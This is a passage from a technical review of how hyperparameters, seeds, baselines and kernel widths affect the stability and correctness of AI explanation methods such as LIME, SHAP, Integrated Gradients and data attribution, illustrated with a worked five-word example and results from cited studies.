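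Bansal and colleagues warn that users may conclude from such heatmaps that two very different classifiers work alike. The warning is reasonable. The experiment shows that a larger sample can make an explanation more stable but less useful for telling two models apart. It does not show that the smoothed heatmaps are wrong, because both networks classified every picture correctly and may partly rely on the same regions.

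SmoothGrad's noise strength also affected its explanations. When the noise changed from 20% to 10% or 30%, the Spearman correlation with the reference was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one.

### How kernel width enters LIME's weights

Bansal and colleagues did not vary LIME's kernel width, but Garreau and von Luxburg worked out its effect for tables. If a sample differs from the input in $k$ features, its weight is $e^{-k/2\nu^2}$. Every changed feature therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor, $q=e^{-1/2\nu^2}$. With coin-flip deletion, this has the same effect on the converged explanation as counting all samples equally but keeping each word with probability $r=1/(1+q)$ instead of one half. Their general formula then reduces to

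$$\beta_j=E_r[f\mid z_j=1]-E_r[f\mid z_j=0]$$

where $E_r$ is the average over samples drawn with that probability.

In the five-word document, words 1 to 3 add fixed amounts, so their weights are the same at every width. Keeping word 4 instead of deleting it changes the score by $0.40\,s_5$, and the average of $s_5$ is $2r-1$. The weight of word 4, and by symmetry of word 5, is therefore

$$\beta_4=0.40\,(2r-1)=0.40\,\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

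| Kernel width | Weight of a copy missing one word | Chance of keeping a word | Weight of words 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.68 (default for five columns) | 0.84 | 54% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 62% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 88% | 0.30 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 100% | 0.40 |

These widths are on a different scale from those for text, where LIME measures distance differently, but both versions have the same two extremes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) equates a very wide kernel, which weights all samples equally, with the Banzhaf value, the average effect of a feature over all subsets of the others. It equates a very narrow kernel with occlusion of one feature at a time.

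Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless write that all the weights go to zero as the kernel narrows, and their experiments with LIME show this. Their formula, which leaves out the penalty $\lambda$, gives 0.40. The difference comes from the penalty, which outweighs the samples when the kernel is very narrow. With 5,000 samples of the five-word document, the penalty lowers the weight of word 4 to about 0.15 at a width of 0.3 and to almost zero at 0.2.

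Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues found the same collapse on real data in *s-LIME* (2022), which is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME. When they explained a random forest that classifies wines, a kernel width of 0.1 gave every feature a weight of zero, and widening the kernel from the default 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. Their remedy is to draw samples close to the input by fading features slightly instead of deleting them. The weights then approach the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. This does not work for text, because a word cannot be partly deleted, and it is of little use for a random forest, whose score changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere.

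Changing the width can also reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose word 4 of the example also subtracted 0.10 whenever it was present. Its weight would be −0.10 with an infinitely wide kernel and +0.30 with a very narrow one, and would change sign at a width of about 1. Mardaoui and Garreau found a real case in which the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The sign changes not far from the default width of 0.25.

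There is no agreed way to choose the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel, which keeps the weights away from the region where they vanish or change sign. However, in the simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), narrower kernels recovered more clearly how feature importance depended on conditions built into the data. A wide kernel gives a steadier explanation but averages over such conditions, so the choice depends on the explanation's purpose.

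If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, kernel width does not affect LIME's converged weights, but the number of ranges into which LIME divides a column does. For a linear model with coefficient $\lambda_j$, Garreau and von Luxburg derive a weight of $\lambda_j$ times the amount by which the average value in the input's range exceeds the average over the other ranges. For example, a column's values might be spread evenly from −10 to 10, with an input value of 1 and a coefficient of 1. With four ranges, the input's range averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the weight is 3.33. With five, the input falls into the middle range and both averages are 0, so the weight is 0, as if the feature had no effect.

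### Baselines and steps in Integrated Gradients

For Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline can affect a word's weight far more than the number of steps does. In the five-word document, changing the baseline changed word 4's weight by 0.40, while using only 20 steps changed it by 0.02.

Bansal and colleagues kept the step count at 100 in their image experiments, so they did not test its effect there. They varied the number of runs, from different baselines, that they averaged. With more runs, the ordinary classifiers' heatmaps grew more similar to the robust classifiers' gradient multiplied by the pixel values, as happened with SmoothGrad.

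Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use 200 steps and a black baseline but change how the method distributes the score. At each step $k$ on the way from the baseline to the picture, the score changes by some amount $\delta f^{(k)}$. Their method divides this amount among the pixels according to the squares of their gradients $g_i$:

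$$\phi_i=\sum_k \frac{\exp\big(g_i^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(g_j^2/\tau\big)}\;\delta f^{(k)}$$

The temperature $\tau$, a new setting, gives nearly all of the score to the few pixels with the steepest gradients when it is low, and divides the score almost equally when it is high. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that about 3 worked well for several networks. Correctness and localisation were best at intermediate temperatures. Stability improved sharply up to about 3 and then levelled off, while the heatmaps kept getting less noisy at higher temperatures.

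They added noise to the pictures and kept the settings fixed, so the stability they measured is input robustness. Part of the gain comes from the choice of measure. On six networks, the largest change in the heatmap was 31 to 200 times smaller than for the next-best method. But a method that spreads the score thinly over all pixels has small weights, so its changes are small too. When they measured changes relative to the size of the heatmap and of the input, the advantage fell to between 1.4 and 13 times.

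The effect of a temperature of 3 also depends on the scale of the score. The gradients in the five-word document never exceed 0.40, so at this temperature all five words get weights between 0.19 and 0.20, regardless of how much they affect the score. Such an explanation would be very stable but nearly uninformative. Expressing the score in percentage points would multiply the squared gradients by 10,000 and concentrate the weights again.

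Myana and colleagues also tried twelve baselines on two networks. Single-colour baselines gave results close to those from a black baseline, while other kinds differed more. A user who checks only black, white and grey may therefore underestimate how much the baseline matters.

### Attribution to training data

The same problem arises when the explanation lists training examples instead of input features. Such methods estimate how much each example contributed to a prediction, which can help find wrong labels or choose better training data. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the first large study of these methods' settings. It tested several methods on a model that recognizes handwritten digits, one that classifies photographs, and GPT-2, which predicts text.

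Many of these methods build on the influence function. With $\nabla f$ and $\nabla L_i$ as the gradients of the prediction and of the error on training example $i$ with respect to the model's internal numbers, it estimates the example's influence as

$$-\nabla f^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L_i$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature $h$, the formula divides by $h+\lambda$. If $h$ is 0.001, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes the divisor ten times as large. If $h$ is 1, the same change increases the divisor by only about 1%. $\lambda$ therefore controls how much the flat directions, where $h$ is small, count.

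Wang and colleagues judged each setting by how well the attributions predicted the outputs of retrained models. They retrained each model on 50 random subsets of its data, added up the estimated influences of the examples in each subset, and computed Spearman's correlation between these sums and the new models' outputs. For one version of the influence function, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation. The correlation measures correctness rather than consistency, but it could not have tripled unless the attributions had changed a good deal.

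The settings also affected one another. Some methods compress the gradients to fewer dimensions to save computation. For TRAK, one of these methods, earlier results had puzzlingly become worse with more dimensions. Wang and colleagues found that this happened because $\lambda$ was too small, and that more dimensions gave better results once they tuned it. Varying only the number of dimensions would have led to the wrong conclusion. Bansal and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so their experiments could not reveal an interaction of this kind.

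Results also depended on when in training the model was saved. The model saved after five rounds of training worked best for the digits and poorly for the photographs. An earlier saved copy is a different model, so strictly speaking this setting changes the model rather than the explanation method. The usual tests for comparing settings require hundreds or thousands of retrained models, so Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining.

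### Components inside a language model

Researchers also explain language models by their internal components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally features that a person can recognise. Its training starts from random numbers, which are set by a seed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across seeds among the challenges of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that absorb one another or split.

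This instability is harder to deal with than LIME's. A new seed in LIME changes the weights of identifiable words, whereas a new seed here can change the dictionary itself, so one has to match the features of two runs before comparing them. More data may not help either. If two concepts always occur together, a dictionary with one feature for both can reproduce the activity as well as a dictionary with a feature for each. The seed may then determine which of several equally good descriptions a run produces, and the runs have no single explanation to converge on. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have recently called for claims about models' internals to be reproducible and open to refutation.

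### Which settings matter most

The five-word document allows a direct comparison because its exact weights are known. The figure for length comes from the linear version of the example and uses LIME's own method of deleting words.

| Setting | Change | Shift in a word's weight |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, sample size | unlimited to 1,000 | typically 0.013 |
| LIME, length | three words to one | 0.10 |
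| LIME, kernel width | infinite to nearly zero | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients, steps | unlimited to 20 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline | empty to word 5 only | 0.40 |

Here the settings that change the question an explanation answers matter most, and those that only affect how well the answer is estimated matter least. Studies of real models only partly agree. In the image experiments, the number of superpixels and the size of the sliding patch affected accuracy most, but LIME's seed changed the heatmaps most. Sampling error was probably still large with 50 superpixels and at most about 1,000 samples. For tabular data, kernel width and the number of ranges could reorder features or remove their weights. In training-data attribution, $\lambda$ mattered most in combination with the number of dimensions.

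None of these studies varied explanation length alongside the other settings, so they did not test how its effect compares with that of kernel width or the baseline on real models. Bansal and colleagues had no length to vary because a heatmap gives every pixel a value, and Garreau and von Luxburg left feature selection out of their analysis.

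## Whether a stable explanation is a correct one

A user who has drawn enough samples and tried several seeds may end up with an explanation that no longer changes. Whether that is a reason to believe it depends on an argument with three premises:

1. A precise question about a prediction has one correct answer.
2. Changing an estimation setting, such as the sample size or the seed, leaves the question the same.
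3. Two conflicting answers to the same question cannot both be correct.

It follows that if two such settings give conflicting explanations, at least one of the explanations is wrong. One can even put a lower limit on the error. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two lists of weights and $T$ is the correct list, then

$$\lVert E_1-E_2\rVert\le\lVert E_1-T\rVert+\lVert E_2-T\rVert$$

so at least one of the errors is half the distance between the explanations or more. Suppose one run of LIME gives word 2 of the five-word document a weight of 0.26 and another gives it 0.34. One of the runs is then off by at least 0.04, and we can say so without knowing the correct weight. The argument counts against LIME at that sample size, and against LIME in general only if the conflict persists at every sample size the user can afford. It also applies only to real conflicts. If the runs report intervals, such as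 0.29 ± 0.025 and 0.31 ± 0.025, both can be right.

The reverse argument, from agreement to correctness, fails. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are identical, the inequality puts no limit on their errors. For a method whose runs average out to the converged explanation $E^*$, the mean squared error has two parts:

$$\overline{\lVert \hat E-T\rVert^2}=\overline{\lVert \hat E-E^*\rVert^2}+\lVert E^*-T\rVert^2$$

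The bar stands for the average over runs. The first part is the scatter of the runs, and the second is the distance between the converged explanation and the correct one. The average squared distance between two independent runs is twice the scatter, so comparing runs measures the scatter but gives no information about how far the converged explanation is from the correct one.

In the five-word document, the scatter with 1,000 samples is about 0.0008 for all five weights together. If the user wants to know how far the score falls when one word disappears, the right answer is 0.40 for word 4 and 0.40 for word 5, but LIME with an infinitely wide kernel converges to zero for both. The second part of the error is then $0.40^2+0.40^2=0.32$, or 400 times the scatter. Unlimited sampling would make the explanation perfectly stable but remove only about 0.25% of the error.

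Measurement theory makes the same distinction between reliability and validity. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is reliable, because repeated weighings agree, but it is not valid. Reliability limits validity, because the correlation between a test and what it should measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.70, but even a test with a reliability of 1 can have a correlation of zero. Validity is harder to check for an explanation than for a scale, because the user of a black-box model seldom has an equivalent of the known weight that would reveal the scale's error.

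### Explanations that survive everything

An extreme counterexample is an explanation that is the same for every input. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, mention it as a warning about their own measure of input robustness. They take the set $\Phi(x)$ of top features at input $x$ and look for the nearby input $y$ whose set overlaps with it least:

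$$\mathrm{SENS}=1-\min_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\frac{|\Phi(y)\cap\Phi(x)|}{|\Phi(x)|}$$

(The paper's formula uses a maximum, but its description fits a minimum.) A constant explanation gets the best possible score of 0. It also gets the best score when the settings change. For example, a program that always returns the first three words of a text, whatever the model, sample size or kernel width, has an explanation consistency of 1.

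Real methods can also score well on stability and poorly on correctness, or the other way round. Hsieh and colleagues measured the sensitivity of several methods on handwritten digits, where a lower score means a more stable explanation. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, scored 0.20, SHAP 0.52 and a random ranking 0.85. Their own method, Greedy-AS, looks for the pixels where the smallest changes would alter the prediction. It scored 0.61, making it the least stable apart from the random ranking, yet it did best on their two tests of correctness. This is partly because they designed it for those tests, but it also came first on a standard deletion test with random replacement values. They suspect that the network itself reacts sharply to small changes, so a correct explanation must too.

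Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a subtler case among widely used methods. They reasoned that a heatmap that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. In another, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

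The plain gradient changed a good deal in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and from its combination with GradCAM hardly changed, however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training data. Guided Backpropagation makes no random draws, so it gives the same heatmap every time it is run on the same input and network, but in this test its heatmaps depended more on the photograph than on the network.

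The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the similarity measure. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rank correlation of the explanation's absolute weights was still high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline probably survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the product keeps the shape of the picture even when the gradient is random. Someone judging the explanation only by eye could mistake it for a sensible one.

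A method can pass such a test and still be wrong, although one that fails cannot explain what the network has learned. For example, reversing every sign in the gradient would give heatmaps that respond to random weights exactly as much as the gradient does. Results also vary by degree, and there is no agreed value at which a method fails. When Hsieh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a network, the rank correlation between old and new explanations was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for the gradient and 0.49 for deleting one feature at a time.

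Later work has questioned whether the test was fair to Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, the heatmaps of both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation concentrated on the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model is therefore too general. The paper does not dispute that a heatmap must depend on the model, and it concedes that nobody knows the "correct" heatmaps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) separately criticises randomising a network from the top down.

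None of these methods was designed to deceive, but people can build models that mislead explanation methods, as Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) note in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*.

### A weight of zero for a word that matters

In the five-word document, LIME with an infinitely wide kernel and exact Shapley values both give word 1 a weight of 0.40 and words 4 and 5 a weight of zero. Yet deleting either word 4 or word 5 lowers the score as much as deleting word 1.

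The zeros are correct for what these methods measure. Both methods average a word's effect over cases with and without the other word of the pair, so the gains and losses cancel. Deleting a single word instead measures its effect in this document with everything else in place. If the user wants to know whether a writer could have left out word 4, the relevant value is 0.40, and narrowing the kernel brings LIME close to it.

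The mistake is to read a zero as "the model did not use this word". Shapley values guarantee a zero for a feature that has no effect in any combination, but a feature that does have an effect can also get zero. A list with one number per word cannot show that removing either word 4 or word 5 alone lowers the model's output by 0.40, while removing both leaves it unchanged.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, propose adding numbers for pairs of features. Their interaction term for features $i$ and $j$ is the average score with both fixed at their actual values, minus the averages with only one fixed, plus the overall average:

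$$\Delta^I_{ij}=E[f\mid i,j]-E[f\mid i]-E[f\mid j]+E[f]$$

For words 4 and 5 this gives 0.69 − 0.49 − 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.20. An explanation that lists "words 4 and 5 together: +0.20" shows that the pair matters, which a list of single words would not show however many samples were used.

### Models with known answers

Measuring correctness directly requires a model whose workings are known. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a coefficient $w_j$, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. They explained the sum, known as the log odds, and took $w_jx_j$ as the true contribution of feature $j$. They also used naive Bayes, whose log odds are also a sum of one term per feature.

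They tested LIME and KernelSHAP, each with 5,000 samples, and local permutation importance (LPI). LPI replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and records the average change in the output. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the true contributions across 20 data sets, ignoring signs. For logistic regression, they repeated the test with two other ways of scaling the features.

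| Model and scaling | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, standardised | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression, standardised | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression, from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression, robust scaling | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The scores behind these averages differ widely between data sets. For logistic regression with standardised features, SHAP scored 0.90 on a banknote data set and −0.30 on an insurance data set.

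These are poor results for such simple models. Sampling error can explain little of SHAP's shortfall, because KernelSHAP is exact on a linear function with enough samples. A more likely cause is that the standard answer and the methods measure different things. The exact SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average in the background data, so it measures the feature's contribution relative to that of an average person. Suppose a model adds up two features with coefficients of 1. An applicant has a value of 3 on the first, where the average is also 3, and a value of 2 on the second, where the average is 0. The standard answer is 3 and 2, which ranks the first feature higher, but the SHAP values are 0 and 2, which reverses the order.

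The standard answer also depends on where a feature's scale starts. If a model's coefficient for temperature is 0.1 per degree, the formula $w_jx_j$ gives 20 °C a contribution of 2.0. In kelvins, the same temperature is 293 and contributes 29.3, even though adjusting the model's constant keeps its predictions the same. This probably explains most of the fall in LPI's score from 0.55 to 0.17, since LPI does not depend on where the scale starts, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found that scaling barely affected the models' accuracy. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) avoids the problem by subtracting each feature's training average in its standard answer for a linear task.

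Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues don't explain why LPI so often beat SHAP, which in theory it should not. When a model is a sum of separate linear terms, LPI gives $w_j(\bar x_j-x_j)$, which has the same size as the SHAP value if both methods use the same background data. Since the comparison ignores signs, the two methods should have produced the same ranking. Their different scores must come from the experiment's setup, perhaps from the background data or a limit on the number of features.

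The study also compared correctness with input robustness. For logistic regression, LIME's explanations changed far more than those of the other methods when the input changed (2.17, compared with 0.17 for SHAP and 0.19 for LPI, where lower is more robust). Yet LIME was the most accurate by both cosine and Euclidean similarity. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are "orthogonal". Results from three methods are weak evidence for that conclusion. The study also added noise as large as the normal variation in the data, and a correct explanation should change when a person's data change that much.

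Carmichael and Scheirer took more care to compare matching quantities. They built models as sums of separate functions, some using several features, so that each function's output was its true contribution. For SHAP, they added the average true contribution back to each value before comparing. They tested 2,000 artificial formulas and seven models trained on real data. The table shows the cosine distance between the explanations and the true contributions, which is 0 when their directions match perfectly.

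| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Boston | smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| House prices in Boston | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
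| Handwritten digits | image network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

With the average contributions added back, SHAP now looks almost perfect, partly because this correction supplies part of the answer. If contributions barely varied from person to person, even an explanation of all zeros would score well after it. But this cannot be the whole reason, because a variant called SHAPR got the same correction and still had distances of 0.111 to 0.209. SHAPR accounts for correlations between features, so it can credit one feature for information that the model takes from another. This counts as an error when the standard answer comes from the model's formula.

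LIME's large distances are also partly due to how Carmichael and Scheirer calculated each feature's contribution. They multiplied LIME's coefficient by the feature's value, which gives the contribution only if the effect is a straight line through zero. If a feature's effect is $x^2$ and its value is 3, its contribution is 9, but the slope there is 6, so the product is 18. This test would therefore score LIME as wrong by a factor of two even if it had found the correct slope.

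On the artificial formulas, the errors of all five methods grew with the number of features and the number and size of the interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". They add that users can adjust a method's settings until the explanation looks right, but the settings that give the most faithful explanation depend on the black box.

### Whose answer key is right

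Known-answer tests differ in how they define the correct explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer compare interacting features only as a group, because their models define no separate contributions for them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines a component's importance as the drop in the model's score when only that component is removed.

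The two tests would give opposite results for the exact Shapley values of the five-word document. Words 4 and 5 together contribute 0.20 to the full document and 0.20 to the empty one, which serves as the baseline. Their Shapley values add up to zero, and adding back the baseline gives the true 0.20, so the error would be zero by Carmichael and Scheirer's measure. By the removal definition, the correct weights are 0.40, 0.30, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.40, and all five Shapley values together have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with them.

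Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used explanation methods on black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in them. Their test extends an earlier one on computer-drawn birds, where one can remove a bird's wings without leaving a hole in the picture. The reference answer comes from the trained model's own responses, so the test does not depend on whether the model learned what its designers intended.

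Many other tests take the correct explanation from the data instead. Researchers generate data with a formula, train a model on them and expect explanations to match the formula. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, objects that the model may have learned something else, so a mismatch can come from the model rather than the explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) makes the same objection and pairs its data with models whose behaviour is set by hand. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded cartoon backgrounds and assumes that the network relies on the shape. This assumption is more plausible here than for real photographs, where a network may recognise a bird by the sky behind it, but the network could still rely on a single corner of a square.

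Akhavan Rahnama considers interpretable models the best source of standard answers, because nobody has to guess what they learned. But he notes that each type of model needs its own definition of the true contributions, and that a method that explains simple models well may not explain complex ones well. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had argued that the test is still useful for ruling out methods, since one that fails on a simple model is unlikely to succeed on a complex one. That is reasonable only if the method and the standard answers address the same question, which may not have been the case in their own experiment.

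The same caution applies to LIRME. Its explanations of search results had high consistency but low correctness, which would otherwise be good evidence that stable explanations can be wrong.

### What deletion tests miss

The correct explanation of a real black-box model is not known, so researchers usually test an explanation by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. In an image, deleting a pixel means overwriting it with a reference value. Hsieh and colleagues point out that this does nothing to a pixel that already has that value. If the reference is black, for example, the test cannot show that the pixels of a black dog matter.

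They measured how much this affects a comparison of methods on handwritten digits, which are white strokes on a black background. The table shows the area under the score curve as they deleted more pixels. A lower number means the score fell faster, so the explanation is rated better.

| Method | Black (0) | Grey (0.5) | White (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66 | 271 | 648 |
| Integrated Gradients | 135 | 259 | 372 |
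| Counterfactual explanation | 841 | 91 | 101 |
| Random ranking | 453 | 393 | 496 |

With black as the reference, SHAP is the best of the nine methods that Hsieh and colleagues tested. The counterfactual method, which looks for changes that would alter the prediction, is far worse than a random ranking. With white as the reference, their positions are reversed. SHAP used a black baseline in every case, so only the test with a black reference matches what SHAP computed. The counterfactual explanation presumably picks out the empty areas where an extra stroke would produce another digit. Both explanations can be correct accounts of the same prediction.

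Interactions between words can also make a deletion test misleading. For the five-word document, an explanation based on single deletions ranks words 1, 4 and 5 joint first. When a test deletes both words 4 and 5, the score ends at its original value, so neither word appears to matter, even though the explanation gave the exact effect of deleting each one alone.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. One remedy is to delete the features from the whole data set and retrain the model, but Akhavan Rahnama notes that this tests a different model from the one the user wanted to explain.

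### Whether one of two conflicting explanations must be wrong

The first half of the argument, from conflict to error, is also disputed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) states that there is no ground truth for the correct explanation, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* calls it "fundamentally ill-defined" for real-world data. If there is no correct explanation, the first premise is false and a conflict between explanations does not prove an error.

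The objection applies to a vague question such as "why did the model predict this?", but not once the user has specified the quantity to be estimated. For a given model and background data, the Shapley values of a prediction are definite numbers, even if computing them exactly is impractical, so if two runs of KernelSHAP give different values, at least one of them is wrong.

Gosiewska and Biecek give a good example of a question that has several correct answers because it is still too vague. Their model predicted whether passengers of the *Titanic* survived, and gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. They explained this prediction with Break Down, which fixes the passenger's features one after another and records how the average prediction changes.

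| Order in which the features are fixed | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex, class, age | −19 points | −7 points | +81 points |
| sex, age, class | −19 points | +48 points | +27 points |

Travelling in second class counts against the boy in the first row and strongly in his favour in the second. Both rows add up to the same total, and neither is wrong. The first compares him with male passengers in general, and the second with small boys, many of whom travelled in third class. Gosiewska and Biecek treat the spread across orders as the uncertainty of the explanation, but more computation would not reduce it, because the order is a question-changing setting, like a baseline or a kernel width.

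Even a precise question can have several correct answers. If the user asks for the four words with the largest weights in the five-word document, both {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} are correct, because words 4 and 5 are tied. Two runs that differ only in the seed can therefore disagree and both be correct. The same can happen when an explanation must name one sufficient reason and the input contains two. If a spam filter blocks every message that contains "lottery" or "inheritance", either word explains why it blocked a message containing both. In such cases, the first premise holds only for an explanation that reports the tie or lists all the sufficient reasons.

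### Blaming the model

A bad score may be due to the model rather than the explanation. Akhavan Rahnama calls the difficulty of telling which is at fault the "blame problem". He finds it in deletion tests, robustness tests, randomisation tests and tests based on synthetic data or human judgment, and argues that only tests against known answers from interpretable models avoid it.

The problem is clearest for input robustness, because a correct explanation may have to change when the input does, as with the decision tree in *ExSum*. Subhash and colleagues link part of an explanation's robustness to the model's curvature, but note that some explanations change faster than the model does.

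Akhavan Rahnama's example for deletion tests is less convincing. LIME marks a bird's body as important, but the network still recognises a bird when the body is removed from the picture. In his view, the test wrongly counts this against LIME, because the network has made a poor prediction about the altered picture. But an explanation should describe the network as it is, and the network may have been using the background all along, in which case LIME's explanation may be wrong. A stronger version of the objection is that the network was not trained on pictures with holes in them, so its output for one may have little to do with how it processed the original.

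He objects to randomisation tests on the grounds that neural networks can learn a good deal even from random labels, so a network trained on shuffled labels may still work in a meaningful way. This is a reasonable objection to the test with shuffled labels, but less so to the test with random weights, since a network whose weights are all random has learned nothing.

Explanation consistency largely avoids the blame problem because the model and the input stay fixed. An explanation needs more samples to reach the same precision when a linear formula fits the model badly, but the user chooses the sample size, so a conflict between two runs still means the sample was too small.

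### One ranking for every retrained model

A proof by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) in *The Attribution Impossibility* seems to show that stability and correctness are incompatible. They require a ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features to have three properties. Here $\varphi_j(f)$ is the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for instance its average absolute SHAP value.

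- **Faithful:** feature $j$ ranks above feature $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model $f$ that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The proof assumes only that, for any two collinear features, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. For example, a lender's data might contain income and the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking then puts income first for every model. But some model relies more on the debt ratio, and a faithful ranking has to put the debt ratio first for that model. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a computer proof-checking language.

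They acknowledge that the logic is simple, and how much the result matters in practice depends on how often the assumption holds. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. In theory, the order of two equally useful collinear features should differ between two retrained models half of the time, and on a breast cancer data set it did 48% of the time. Their formula for the size of the effect is less accurate. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, it predicts that the favoured feature will look $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but they measured 2.0 for the simplest trees and 1.3 for trees with three levels. They describe such predictions as correct only to an order of magnitude.

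In this theorem the model varies, and the rankings describe a whole model rather than one prediction. In the terms used here, this is stability under retraining. If one model relies on income and another on the debt ratio, their correct explanations differ, and the difference does not come from the sample size or kernel width. A lender troubled by this has reason to worry about the training procedure.

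Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the SHAP importances of at least 25 retrained models and reports a tie where the features are interchangeable. The number of models needed to separate two features is

$$M=\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap in importance and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. This is the same kind of rule as the one for LIME's sample size, with models in place of perturbed samples, and it likewise has no finite answer for an exact tie. The averaged ranking describes what models of this kind tend to learn. It can be wrong about the one model in use. If that model relies almost entirely on income, a tie between income and the debt ratio would misinform the applicant it rejected.

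The proof also works if we keep the model fixed and vary the kernel width instead. In the five-word document, LIME's converged weights put word 2 above word 4 at a width of 0.25 and below it at 0.10, so no complete ranking can be faithful at both widths and stay the same. The proof does not carry over to the sample size or the seed, because all runs at a given width approach the same converged weights. Ranking the words by those weights is faithful, stable and, apart from ties, complete.
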